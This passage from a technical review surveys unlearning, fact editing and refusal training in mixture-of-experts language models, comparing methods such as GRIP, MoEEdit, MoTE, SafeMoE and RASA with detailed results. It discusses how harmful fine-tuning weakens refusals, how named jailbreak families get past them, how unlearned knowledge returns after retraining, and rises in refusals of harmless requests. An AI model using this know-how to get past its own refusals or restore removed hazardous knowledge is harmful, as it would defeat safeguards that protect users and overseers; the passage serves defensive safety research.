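*SEUF* found no recovery of the removed knowledge when it searched for adversarial prompts against one of its models, but further training is a harder test. Jin, Ma and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens after unlearning on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With RMU, the best of the ordinary methods, the score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. With REX, which deletes its added experts, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. Unlearning seems to last longer when experts are deleted than when they are changed in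 place, although 42.8% is still well above chance.

### Expert choice compared with router constraints

TRACE (Xie and colleagues) attributes the damage from unlearning to training the wrong experts, or experts that the retain set hardly protects, while GRIP attributes it to changes in which experts the router selects. Each method preserves much more of the model's general ability than ordinary unlearning does, so either explanation could be at least partly right.

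*GRIP*'comparison of training one expert with training all of them separates the two explanations better than any other result. Replacing the soft penalty with a hard router constraint raised MMLU by 2 points when one expert was trained and by 18 points when all were. A hard router constraint therefore matters most when unlearning can change many experts.

The choice of experts must also affect general ability in some way that average routing stability doesn't measure. Under the soft penalty, training one expert gave almost the same stability as training all of them, but MMLU scores differed by 11 points.

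The two explanations also overlap. Training fewer experts changes the residual stream in fewer places, which should keep the inputs to later routers closer to the originals. TRACE may therefore work partly by keeping routing stable, but Xie and colleagues don't report routing stability. Stable routing would also explain why TRACE does well with frozen routers, although freezing them didn't help when *GRIP* trained all the experts.

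Neither study tests the other's method. *GRIP* names SEUF as the only earlier method designed for unlearning in MoE models, and Xie and colleagues compare TRACE with SEUF and ESFT. The closest common comparison is with SEUF on Qwen1.5-MoE, where TRACE scored 9 points higher on MMLU in one study and GRIP scored 8 to 10 points higher in the other. The studies used different unlearning objectives and test prompts, so these gains don't show which method is better.

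An editor could use both TRACE and GRIP. GRIP's correction after training looks easier to add than its constraints, because TRACE already freezes the routers during training. Testing TRACE with and without this correction, and measuring routing stability and recovery each time, would show how much of the remaining damage comes from routing.

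## Rewriting facts in the experts' down-projections

When correcting a single fact, the editor knows exactly which answer the model should give and can calculate the change to the down-projections directly. Unlearning instead trains the chosen experts in many small steps, because the editor knows what to remove from the model but not what the new weights should be.

### The down-projection as a memory

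The calculation treats a feed-forward network as a memory for facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Bing Videos, owner and Microsoft. When the model reads "Bing Videos is owned by", the hidden features act as a key that identifies the subject and relation. The down-projection multiplies each of its columns by one of these features and adds the results to produce the value, a vector that moves the model towards "Microsoft". To change the owner to Google, the editor keeps the same key and changes the value that the down-projection returns for it.

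Several experts in an MoE model may contribute to recalling a fact. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the input vectors for the fact's subject, which weakened the model's preference for the true answer. They then restored the original output of one layer, or of one expert, at the last token of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring a single expert in layer 44 produced 51% of the recovery from restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral 8x7B, restoring the expert they picked in the same way helped less than restoring other active experts, and only the effect of restoring the router-selected pair stood out. Lu and colleagues caution that these effects don't identify where a model stores its knowledge.

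*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports how well models recall capital cities without the experts they use most for that task. The score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first. Excluding the top ten experts lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE, but only from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral. Editing one expert could therefore leave much of the old association in place.

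### The calculation for a dense model

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, set out the usual procedure for a dense model in three steps:

1. Find a layer that matters for recalling the fact, using the same noise-and-restore test.
2. Find the target value. The editor freezes all the weights, adds an adjustable vector to the layer's output at the subject's last token, and trains only that vector until the model predicts the new object. A penalty discourages changes to how the model describes the subject in general.
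3. Calculate a weight change that makes the down-projection produce the target value without the added vector.

For the third step, let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ their target values. K₀ holds keys from text on which the model should behave as before. The editor looks for the change Δ to the down-projection W that minimises

|(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔK₀|² + λ|Δ|²

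where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how far the edited matrix misses the targets, the second how much its output changes on the preserved text, and the third the size of the change. This is a regularised least-squares problem, so one formula gives the answer:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

ROME (2022) edits one fact at a time, matching the target exactly while changing the output on preserved text as little as possible. Suppose an expert has two features, the new fact's key is (1, 1), and the output has to move by r. The smallest change to the weights takes 0.5r from each feature. If preserved text uses the first feature more, with an average square of 4 compared with 1 for the second, ROME takes 0.2r from the first and 0.8r from the second. An ordinary token with features (2, 0) then moves by 0.4r, compared with r under the smallest weight change.

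MEMIT (2023) edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) adds null-space projection, which restricts Δ to directions that the preserved keys don't use, so ΔK₀ is close to zero.

### Solving for many experts at once

An MoE layer has a separate memory in each expert. Gu and colleagues therefore calculate the changes Δ₁ to Δ_N for all N experts together, by minimising

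Σ_i |Σ_n g_in (W_n + Δ_n) k_in − v_i|² + Σ_j |Σ_n g_jn Δ_n k_jn|² + λ Σ_n |Δ_n|²

where i runs over the new facts and j over the preserved examples. W_n is the down-projection of expert n, g_in and k_in are its gate weight and features on example i, and v_i is the target for the layer's routed output. The three terms do the same jobs as in the dense version.

The gate weights couple the experts because each square applies to a sum over all of them. Suppose a fact reaches two experts with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and equally long features. If the editor solved for each expert separately, each would supply the whole change, and the output would move twice as far as it should. If the editor solved for both together with a very small λ, the first expert would supply 69% of the change and the second 31%, in proportion to the squares of their gate weights.

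An editor can turn the joint problem into an ordinary regression by joining the gate-weighted features of all the experts end to end in one vector, ψ_i. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this vector has 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, and at most 6,144 of them are non-zero because only eight experts run. The matrix to invert is 128 times as wide as for a single expert, so inverting it directly takes roughly 128³, or 2 million, times as long. Its 9.7 billion entries take up about 39 gigabytes at four bytes each.

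### How MoEEdit protects routing and solves the problem in blocks

MoEEdit extends AlphaEdit's projection to each expert, so that the updates themselves are designed to preserve the model's behavior on other text. It runs the preservation text through the model and records every expert's features. For each expert, it then finds the directions that these features hardly use, those with an eigenvalue below 0.02 in the features' covariance matrix. The projector P_n keeps only these directions, and every update has the form Δ_n = Δ̂_n P_n.

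On a preserved token, P_n removes nearly all of the feature vector, so Δ_n k_n ≈ 0 and the expert's output barely changes. If this holds for every selected expert, the layer adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream as before. The change in later routers' inputs, δu, which causes routing shift, is then close to zero, so those routers select the same experts. GRIP applies the same kind of projection to the routers' weights.

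The projection also limits what an editor can write, because the edit can use only the part of a new fact's features that lies in free directions. If this part has a tenth of the original squared length, the smallest sufficient update has ten times the squared size. If this part is zero in every selected expert, this method can't write the new fact into that layer.

With the projectors in place, MoEEdit solves for one expert at a time and holds the others fixed, a method called block coordinate descent. It subtracts what the other experts already contribute from the target and calls the remainder r_i⁽⁻ⁿ⁾. With k̃_in = P_n k_in, the best update for expert n is

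Δ̂_n = (Σ_i g_in r_i⁽⁻ⁿ⁾ k̃_inᵀ) (Σ_i g_in² k̃_in k̃_inᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix to invert is only 768 by 768. MoEEdit makes several passes over the experts that the current batch uses, visiting them in random order. In a speed test on artificial data, solving for the experts jointly became infeasible beyond about 60 experts, while the time needed to solve block by block stayed nearly constant up to 128.

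Both approaches reach the same solution if the block method runs for enough passes, but a few may not be enough. In the example with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the projected features have length 10 and λ is 1. If MoEEdit solves for the first expert first, that expert supplies 97% of the change after one pass and still about 90% after four, compared with 68% in the joint solution. Real batches are more complicated, but slow redistribution like this could help explain why, in Gu and colleagues' tests, specificity kept rising gradually with more passes after success on the edited facts had levelled off. They recommend 6 to 10 passes, although their main experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B used 4.

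### Results for MoEEdit

Gu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of factual edits, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, so that the model can't already know the new answer, and yields three scores:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- **Generalisation** is the same share for reworded prompts.
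- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the true answer is still more probable. After an edit to the owner of Bing Videos, for example, the model should still name Microsoft as the owner of OneDrive.

For zsRE, the first two scores require the new answer to be the model's top prediction, and specificity is accuracy on unrelated questions. These are the results after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in percent:

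| Method | CounterFact: efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | zsRE: efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 41.3 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a size limit | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
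| MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 42.8 |

MoEEdit made nearly all the CounterFact edits and lost only 3.5 points of specificity. AdaLoRA's CounterFact scores are all close to 50%, the score a model would get by choosing randomly between the old and new answers. Its zsRE scores of about 4% also suggest that it badly damaged the model.

Fine-tuning changed only layer 30, AdaLoRA changed all the layers, and MoEEdit changed layers 3 to 7, so part of the difference in the table may come from which layers each method changed.

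On gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and selects 4, MoEEdit reached 95.9% efficacy and 81.1% specificity on CounterFact, but only 44.1% generalisation. The old answer was still more probable than the new one on more than half of the reworded prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning generalised better, at 58.4%, but its specificity was 55.7%.

MoEEdit's high routing stability on Qwen3-30B-A3B is useful evidence because Gu and colleagues measured it on CounterFact examples they hadn't edited, as well as on the text they used to build the projectors. Removing the projectors raised the average divergence between the original and edited gate weights from 0.02 to 0.083.

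### How MoTE makes the calculation smaller

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, propose a faster editor called MoTE. It relies on the Woodbury identity, a rule for replacing the inverse of a large matrix with that of a smaller one. Let the columns of Ψ be the long vectors ψ_i for a batch of T facts, and let R hold the changes in output that these facts need. The joint solution can take either of two forms:

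R Ψᵀ (ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = R (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀ

ΨΨᵀ has a row for every feature of every expert (98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), while ΨᵀΨ has one for every fact in the batch. A batch of 50 facts therefore needs only a 50 by 50 inversion, however many experts the layer has, though multiplying the matrices still takes longer with more experts. Each entry of ΨᵀΨ measures how much two facts overlap, and it is zero if they share no experts. Maksimov and colleagues note that batches well above 1,000 edits require a lot of computation.

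MoTE also restricts the form of the update. The down-projections of all the experts in a layer make up a three-dimensional block of numbers, 128 × 2,048 × 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. MoTE applies a Tucker decomposition, which describes such a block by a small core and one matrix of main directions for each dimension. It computes the three matrices once from the existing weights, then solves only for a new core. The update for expert j is

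Δ_j = U_out (Σ_a U_e[j, a] G_a) U_inᵀ P_j

The matrices G_a are slices of the core that all the experts share, and U_e[j, a] determines how much of G_a expert j receives. U_in and U_out contain the main input and output directions, and P_j is the same kind of null-space projector as in MoEEdit. Maksimov and colleagues argue that because experts trained together have a shared structure, an update should follow that structure too.

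Because of this sharing, MoTE generally changes every expert in the layer, including those that the edited facts never reach, whereas MoEEdit changes only the experts that run on the batch. The projectors are therefore essential. Without them, MoTE's CounterFact scores, including efficacy, were close to 50% on all three test models.

MoTE also saves time by solving for the core only once, at the last edited layer. When it edits layers 3 to 7, it applies the full core in layer 7, half in layer 6, a third in layer 5, and so on, using each layer's own direction matrices. MoEEdit instead collects new features and solves again at each layer. MoTE's shortcut needs more evidence, because the formulas don't match the directions of one layer to those of another, so the copied core may not move the earlier layers' outputs towards the target. Comparing MoTE with a version that edits only the last layer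 would show how much the copies contribute.

### MoTE's speed and edit quality

Maksimov and colleagues reran MoEEdit and compared it with MoTE on 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50. Stability in the table is the range over three groups of layers, measured on unedited examples.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Stability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 97.9% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 0.87–0.90 | 477 s |
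| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE | 97.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 0.66–0.70 | 77 s |
| gpt-oss-20b, MoEEdit | 96.9% | 38.8% | 80.9% | 0.76–0.81 | 469 s |
| gpt-oss-20b, MoTE | 94.6% | 37.6% | 81.9% | 0.69–0.75 | 89 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoEEdit | 93.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.78–0.82 | 717 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoTE | 89.2% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 0.70–0.76 | 113 s |

MoTE was 5.3 to 6.4 times as fast, which fits the claimed speed-up of up to six times. But the timing excluded finding the target value for every fact, a step both methods need. If that step took 400 seconds, for example, MoTE would take 477 seconds on Qwen3-30B-A3B and the other method 877, so MoTE would be only 1.8 times as fast.

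Maksimov and colleagues describe a loss of 0.9 to 4.2 points as highly acceptable, but this range covers only efficacy, and generalisation fell by 10 points on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On zsRE, MoTE was within about 4 points of MoEEdit on every score, and on gpt-oss-20b it did better on generalisation and specificity. Saving a few minutes seems a poor reason to accept weaker edits when a developer is correcting a small set of important facts. The speed would matter more to someone who makes many edits or often repeats them.

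MoTE's selections were less stable on all three models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it replaced between one and two of the eight experts per token. However, MoTE had slightly higher specificity than MoEEdit on gpt-oss-20b, so lower stability didn't always mean more damage to neighbouring facts.

The experiments don't show whether an editor has to give up quality for speed. When Maksimov and colleagues used the Woodbury formula without the Tucker decomposition, editing Qwen3-30B-A3B took 82 seconds, but generalisation was only 69.7%. That version also solved the problem only once, at the last layer. They don't report a version that uses the Woodbury formula and solves again at every layer. Such a version would minimise the same function as MoEEdit at each layer, and might be faster without making the edits worse.

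Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert and 256 routed experts per layer, so these results show that edits to routed experts can work alongside a shared expert. Both methods did worse on it than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it also has twice as many routed experts, and the researchers halved the number of passes for MoEEdit.

MoEEdit's scores also vary between studies. In the rerun on Qwen3-30B-A3B, generalisation on CounterFact fell from 94.1% to 86.5%, and efficacy on zsRE fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. Maksimov and colleagues name a later release of the model, which may explain some of the difference.

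MoEEdit lost more specificity in a test by Cai and colleagues, who made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, an MoE model that also looks up stored vectors for short word sequences. MoEEdit reached 99.1% efficacy, but its generalisation was 67.1%, and specificity fell from 86.8% to 63.5%. Their own method, EngramEdit, changes only the stored vectors and reached 97.0% generalisation and 85.2% specificity. The model may not be the reason for MoEEdit's larger loss, because Cai and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and made twice as many edits as Gu and colleagues.

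They also tested whether models could use edited facts to answer questions that require several steps of reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best of the other methods, which included MoEEdit. A model can therefore give the new answer to a direct question and still fail to reason with it.

### The missing test of general capability

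Neither Gu and colleagues nor Maksimov and colleagues report results on MMLU or any other test of general capability after editing. Specificity measures only short factual answers, so it can't replace such a test.

Tests of older editors show that edit success and scores on neighbouring facts can miss damage to a model's general abilities. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports MMLU scores after 1,000 edits made one after another. AlphaEdit left a Qwen model at 27.5% and MEMIT left a Mistral model at 24.3%, both close to chance, even though every edit succeeded and the scores on neighbouring facts looked unremarkable. MEMIT left the Qwen model at 60.5%, so the damage depends on the combination of method and model.

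Damage can also appear only after many more edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) extended the original tests from 3,000 to 10,000 edits and found no sudden collapse, but the MMLU score, measured as F1, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also found that AlphaEdit performed well at first on Llama3-8B but declined more noticeably after many edits.

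MoEEdit and MoTE both use AlphaEdit's main safeguard, so 1,000 edits may reduce an MoE model's general ability. MoEEdit's stable routing is encouraging, but the experts the router still selects could be damaged.

### What the projection leaves unprotected

The null-space guarantee covers only the examples used to build the projectors. If those examples contain no legal Czech or medical abbreviations, features that appear only in such text will look unused, and an edit may change them.

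Rarely used experts have the weakest protection. Maksimov and colleagues describe the preservation sample as 100,000 activations. If these were tokens and the router spread them evenly, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 6,250. An expert that received only 300 would have at least 468 of its 768 directions marked as free, because 300 tokens can span at most 300 directions. The editor can reduce this problem by sampling until every edited expert has received enough tokens.

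### Correcting facts compared with removing hazards

The MoEEdit and MoTE experiments test only factual correction, not hazardous knowledge, refusal or any other safety behaviour. The methods' high efficacy is therefore not evidence that they can make a model refuse harmful requests or forget how to carry out an attack.

The closest safety use of fact editing is correcting a dangerous error, such as an outdated drug warning. zsRE is the better guide here, because a CounterFact edit counts as a success even if the model's top prediction is neither the old answer nor the new one. MoEEdit scored 78.0% on zsRE generalisation with Qwen3-30B-A3B, so more than a fifth of reworded questions still didn't get the new answer.

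Removing hazardous knowledge is a different task from rewriting a fact. The calculation makes a new answer more probable than the old one, but it has no term for erasing the old association, which may remain in other layers or experts. Hazardous knowledge also often consists of long procedures, which an editor can't easily express as a subject, a relation and a replacement object. If the preservation text includes ordinary biology, and dangerous biology uses the same features, the projectors will also block many of the changes needed for removal.

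## Strengthening refusal through the router and the routed experts

Refusal doesn't fit the form of a factual edit either, because the model has to decline many different requests, however people word them. Studies that strengthen refusal in MoE models therefore train the weights on examples instead of solving for an update. The right weights to train depend on how these models refuse.

The routed part of a layer's output is the sum of g_n · E_n(u) over the selected experts, so refusal could depend on the gate values g_n or the expert outputs E_n(u). If the router sends harmful requests to particular experts that produce refusals, an editor would need to protect or correct that selection. If refusal depends instead on what the selected experts compute, however the router chose them, the editor would need to train the experts.

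*SAFEx* reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut the refusal rate by 22%. But a May 2026 red-teaming study found that routing mostly follows the topic of a request. Both findings could be right, because a question about explosives might go to the same experts as any other chemistry question, and the model might still need a few of those experts to refuse.

Researchers also use the term "safety-critical expert" in different ways. *SAFEx* uses it for experts the model relies on to refuse, and divides them into a group that detects harmful content and a group that controls the response. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it for experts that run more often when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal) succeeds.

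### Keeping harmful requests on their original route

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals, especially if the training data includes harmful examples. This is a risk for any company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that as fine-tuning continued, the routing of harmful requests moved further from the original model's routing and the share of unsafe responses rose. Both changes also occurred with harmless training data, but they were smaller. The two are strongly correlated, but both grow with the number of training steps, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

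Their method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty for this routing shift:

L_reg = average over x and l of KL( p_l(x) ‖ q_l(x) )

Here x is a harmful request and l is a layer. The list p_l(x) gives the router's probabilities for all the experts in the original model, and q_l(x) gives them in the model being trained. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), which is zero only when the two lists match. If the original model gives three experts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.21.

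The method divides the router's scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top expert's probability is 0.67 when τ is 1 and 0.87 when τ is 0.5. A lower temperature therefore makes the penalty depend more on the highest-ranked experts. Kim and colleagues chose the lowest τ that reduced task accuracy by no more than 1%.

SafeMoE computes the penalty on 100 harmful requests, using only the last token of each. It records the original model's probabilities once, trains normally on the task, and by default applies the penalty once per pass through the training data. This added about 2% to training time.

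The table shows results for models fine-tuned on ordinary task data mixed with a smaller number of harmful examples. The tasks were summarising conversations and writing SQL database queries. The task scores measure overlap for summaries and exact matches for SQL. Another model judged whether responses to harmful requests were unsafe.

| Model and task | Unsafe before | Unsafe after fine-tuning | Unsafe with SafeMoE | Task score, fine-tuning | Task score, SafeMoE |
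|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0% | 62% | 5% | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE, SQL | 0% | 64% | 17% | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3% | 49% | 0% | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | 3% | 37% | 1% | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0% | 70% | 1% | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL | 0% | 72% | 4% | 70.1 | 69.1 |

OLMoE is a small open model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer. In every row, SafeMoE left fewer responses unsafe than the best of four defences designed for dense models, which left between 8% and 33% unsafe. Task scores fell only slightly, partly because Kim and colleagues chose τ to limit the loss.

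They also tested five larger models after fine-tuning on harmful data only. They used 570 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | Unsafe: before | Fine-tuned | SafeMoE | MMLU-Redux: before | Fine-tuned | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 81.4% |
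| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% | 78.9% | 66.5% | 78.4% |

SafeMoE kept unsafe responses at 8% or lower on all five. It prevented most of the loss of general ability on Mixtral, but gpt-oss-20b still scored almost 6 points below the original model.

### Whether the routing itself protects refusal

Kim and colleagues conclude that routing has a central role in safety, but their experiments also fit another explanation. In the main tests, low-rank adapters changed only attention. The routers and experts kept their original weights, so any shift in routing came from changes in the routers' inputs.

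The fine-tuned models therefore gave unsafe answers with unchanged experts. One reason could be that the routers no longer selected the experts needed for refusal. But u also feeds into the experts and, through the residual stream, every later layer. If fine-tuning attention removes the information that a request is harmful, the model may fail to refuse even when the routers select the right experts.

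The penalty doesn't separate these causes, because it also trains attention. Restoring the router's scores requires moving u back towards its original value in the directions that the router reads. If those directions carry information about harm, restoring them helps refusal in ways other than through the choice of experts.

When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights on the summarising task, SafeMoE reduced unsafe responses from 58% to 2%, with a slightly higher task score. The method can therefore work even when training can change the experts. But the penalty could again change every weight that affects the routers' inputs, so this test has the same limitation. Forcing the fine-tuned model to use the original selection of experts, without any penalty during training, would test more directly how much selection matters.

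### How safety training can improve refusal through routing alone

SafeMoE is designed to preserve a model's existing refusals. Liang and colleagues study how to add protection against jailbreaks, and they warn that routing can make such training look more successful than it is. If some experts tend to continue a harmful answer and others tend to refuse, training can lower the loss by routing jailbreaks to the experts that refuse. The other experts stay unchanged, and a differently worded prompt may still reach them. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. Unlearning can similarly bypass an expert that holds hazardous knowledge.

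To test for the shortcut, they trained all the weights of OLMoE to refuse jailbreaks and recorded how often its responses were harmless. They then made the trained model use the original model's expert selection while reading the prompt, but let it choose experts normally while writing the answer. They did the same with a model trained by their own method, RASA. The first column lists three published kinds of jailbreak.

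| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Same, original selection | RASA | Same, original selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original expert selection removed between half and three-quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning. The rest remained, so fine-tuning had also changed what the model computes after the experts are selected, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

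This is stronger evidence about routing than a correlation, because the researchers changed the selection directly. But full fine-tuning changes the experts and the attention layers along with the routing, so forcing the old selection combines parts that never ran together in training. Some of the fall may come from this mismatch. RASA also changed the routing of jailbreaks less, by a factor of five to nine in KL divergence, so restoring the original selection was a much smaller change for it.

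Full fine-tuning did a lot of other damage. Training OLMoE this way against DeepInception cut its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 62% to 1%. After full fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 50% to 97% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 5%.

### How RASA repairs experts and then aligns the routers

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing. One is a plain request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak that works. For each expert, it computes

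Δ = share of successful jailbreaks that activate the expert − share of refused requests that activate it

An expert that runs on 30% of the successful jailbreaks and 10% of the refused requests has a Δ of 0.2. RASA selects the experts with the highest values, about 10 to 15% of the total, and repeats two phases for three rounds:

1. It freezes the routers and all other experts, and trains the selected experts to answer the jailbreaks with refusals. Another language model writes the refusals in varied wording, so that the experts don't just memorise one sentence.
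2. It freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat jailbreaks more like the plain requests that the model refuses. The loss is the KL divergence between the average routing probabilities for the two sets of prompts.

Before each round, RASA rechecks the pairs and drops any in which the jailbreak no longer works or the model no longer refuses the plain request.

Liang and colleagues describe the first phase as training under fixed routing, but GRIP's experiments showed that freezing the routers doesn't stop the selection of experts from changing. They add the second phase partly because harmless requests could otherwise start being routed to experts that have learned to refuse. The second loss compares only averages, so it can miss changes in the routing of individual jailbreaks.

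These are the results after training against all three kinds of jailbreak:

| Test | OLMoE: before | After RASA | Qwen3-30B-A3B: before | After RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, FlipAttack | 47% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, Persuasion | 24% | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| MMLU | 38% | 42% | 74% | 81% |
| GSM8K | 62% | 71% | 94% | 92% |
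| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |

General ability appears intact. MMLU and GSM8K scores rose, but Liang and colleagues don't claim these are real improvements, since the training data contained nothing that would teach those skills. The clearest drawback is that the edited models refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the refusal rate rose from one in twenty to almost one in four on harmless questions chosen to provoke refusals.

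RASA also worked on harmful requests from another collection, raising OLMoE's rate of harmless responses under the same three kinds of jailbreak from 20–25% to 87–99%. An attack the researchers designed with RASA in mind succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% against full fine-tuning. Attacks spread over a conversation are still a problem, as a version of RASA adapted for conversations gave harmless responses to only about half of those that adjusted to the model's replies.

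### What the necessity and sufficiency tests show

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the repaired experts were responsible for the improvement in OLMoE. To test necessity, they restored the selected experts' original weights in the repaired model, and the share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. To test sufficiency, they copied the repaired experts into the original model, and the share rose from 10% to 74%.

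Together, the two tests come close to a full comparison of experts and routers:

| | Original routers | RASA's routers |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 10% | 31% |
| Repaired experts | 74% | 100% |

The repaired experts alone account for 64 points of the improvement and the routers alone for 21. Refusal of these jailbreaks therefore depends mainly on what the experts compute, and less on which experts the routers select. This conclusion assumes that the necessity test restored every expert RASA had trained, which it may not have done, because RASA chooses experts again for each batch.

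The control in the necessity test is also weak. When the researchers restored the same number of randomly chosen experts, harmless responses fell only to 92%. But in the runs where they report which experts were selected, RASA had trained only 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. Training would therefore have left about three-quarters of a random sample unchanged, and restoring those experts would have had no effect. A better control would restore a random sample of the experts that training had changed.

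Training one component at a time supports the same conclusion more directly. The table shows harmless responses on the jailbreak used in training.

| Model and jailbreak | Original | Routers only | Selected experts only | RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, FlipAttack | 47% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE, DeepInception | 10% | 8% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepInception | 4% | 6% | 100% | 100% |

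Routing jailbreaks more like refused requests gave almost no protection by itself, and it made the model less safe against FlipAttack. This suggests that the routers' choice of experts isn't enough to trigger refusal, though the test is imperfect because the loss matches only average routing and the inputs to the experts still differ.

However, it's less clear that RASA found the right experts. Training an equal number of random experts made the model equally safe against the trained jailbreak and usually safer against the other two. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by a further 22 to 72 points and lowered scores on a test of truthful answers by as much as 31 points. Liang and colleagues argue that the random experts improved safety mainly by disturbing the routing, but they don't report the restored-selection test for this version. Another explanation is that many different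 sets of experts can learn to refuse, in which case choosing them by Δ would matter mainly because it makes the refusals more selective.

### SAFEx's adapters and MESA's wider spread

*SAFEx* also tests strengthening refusal with low-rank adapters. It compares training adapters on only the group of experts that controls responses, on both safety-critical groups, and on all the experts. It then applies negative weight merging to the group that controls responses, which means subtracting an update from the weights instead of adding it. *SAFEx* reports more refusals of adversarial prompts without retraining the whole model.

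In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) report safety and capability results for a variation of this method. They trained adapters on the 15 most active candidate experts and added the updates to the weights, so their results don't measure *SAFEx*'s negative merging.

They see the reliance on a few experts as a weakness that more training of the same experts can't solve. Their own method, MESA, treats safety training as a problem of allocating resources: it looks for additional experts that can learn to refuse at little cost to other abilities. It ranks experts by how often they run on a mixture of safety and general data, and gives each one a cost of

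C(f) = 1 / ((f + α)(100 − f)²)

where f is the expert's percentile rank, with 0 for the most used. The constant α is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which puts the lowest cost at ranks of 20 and about 27. The most-used experts cost 1.3 times the minimum on the first model and twice the minimum on the second, while experts at rank 90 cost around 20 times as much. In practice, the formula mainly rules out rarely used experts.

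Sun and colleagues justify avoiding rarely used experts with a theorem about how much general ability suffers when an expert's weights change. The theorem assumes that the loss's sensitivity to an expert's weights rises faster than the expert's use falls. If sensitivity rose more slowly, rarely used experts would be the safest to change. The paper's experiments support the assumption, since training rarely used experts damaged general ability more.

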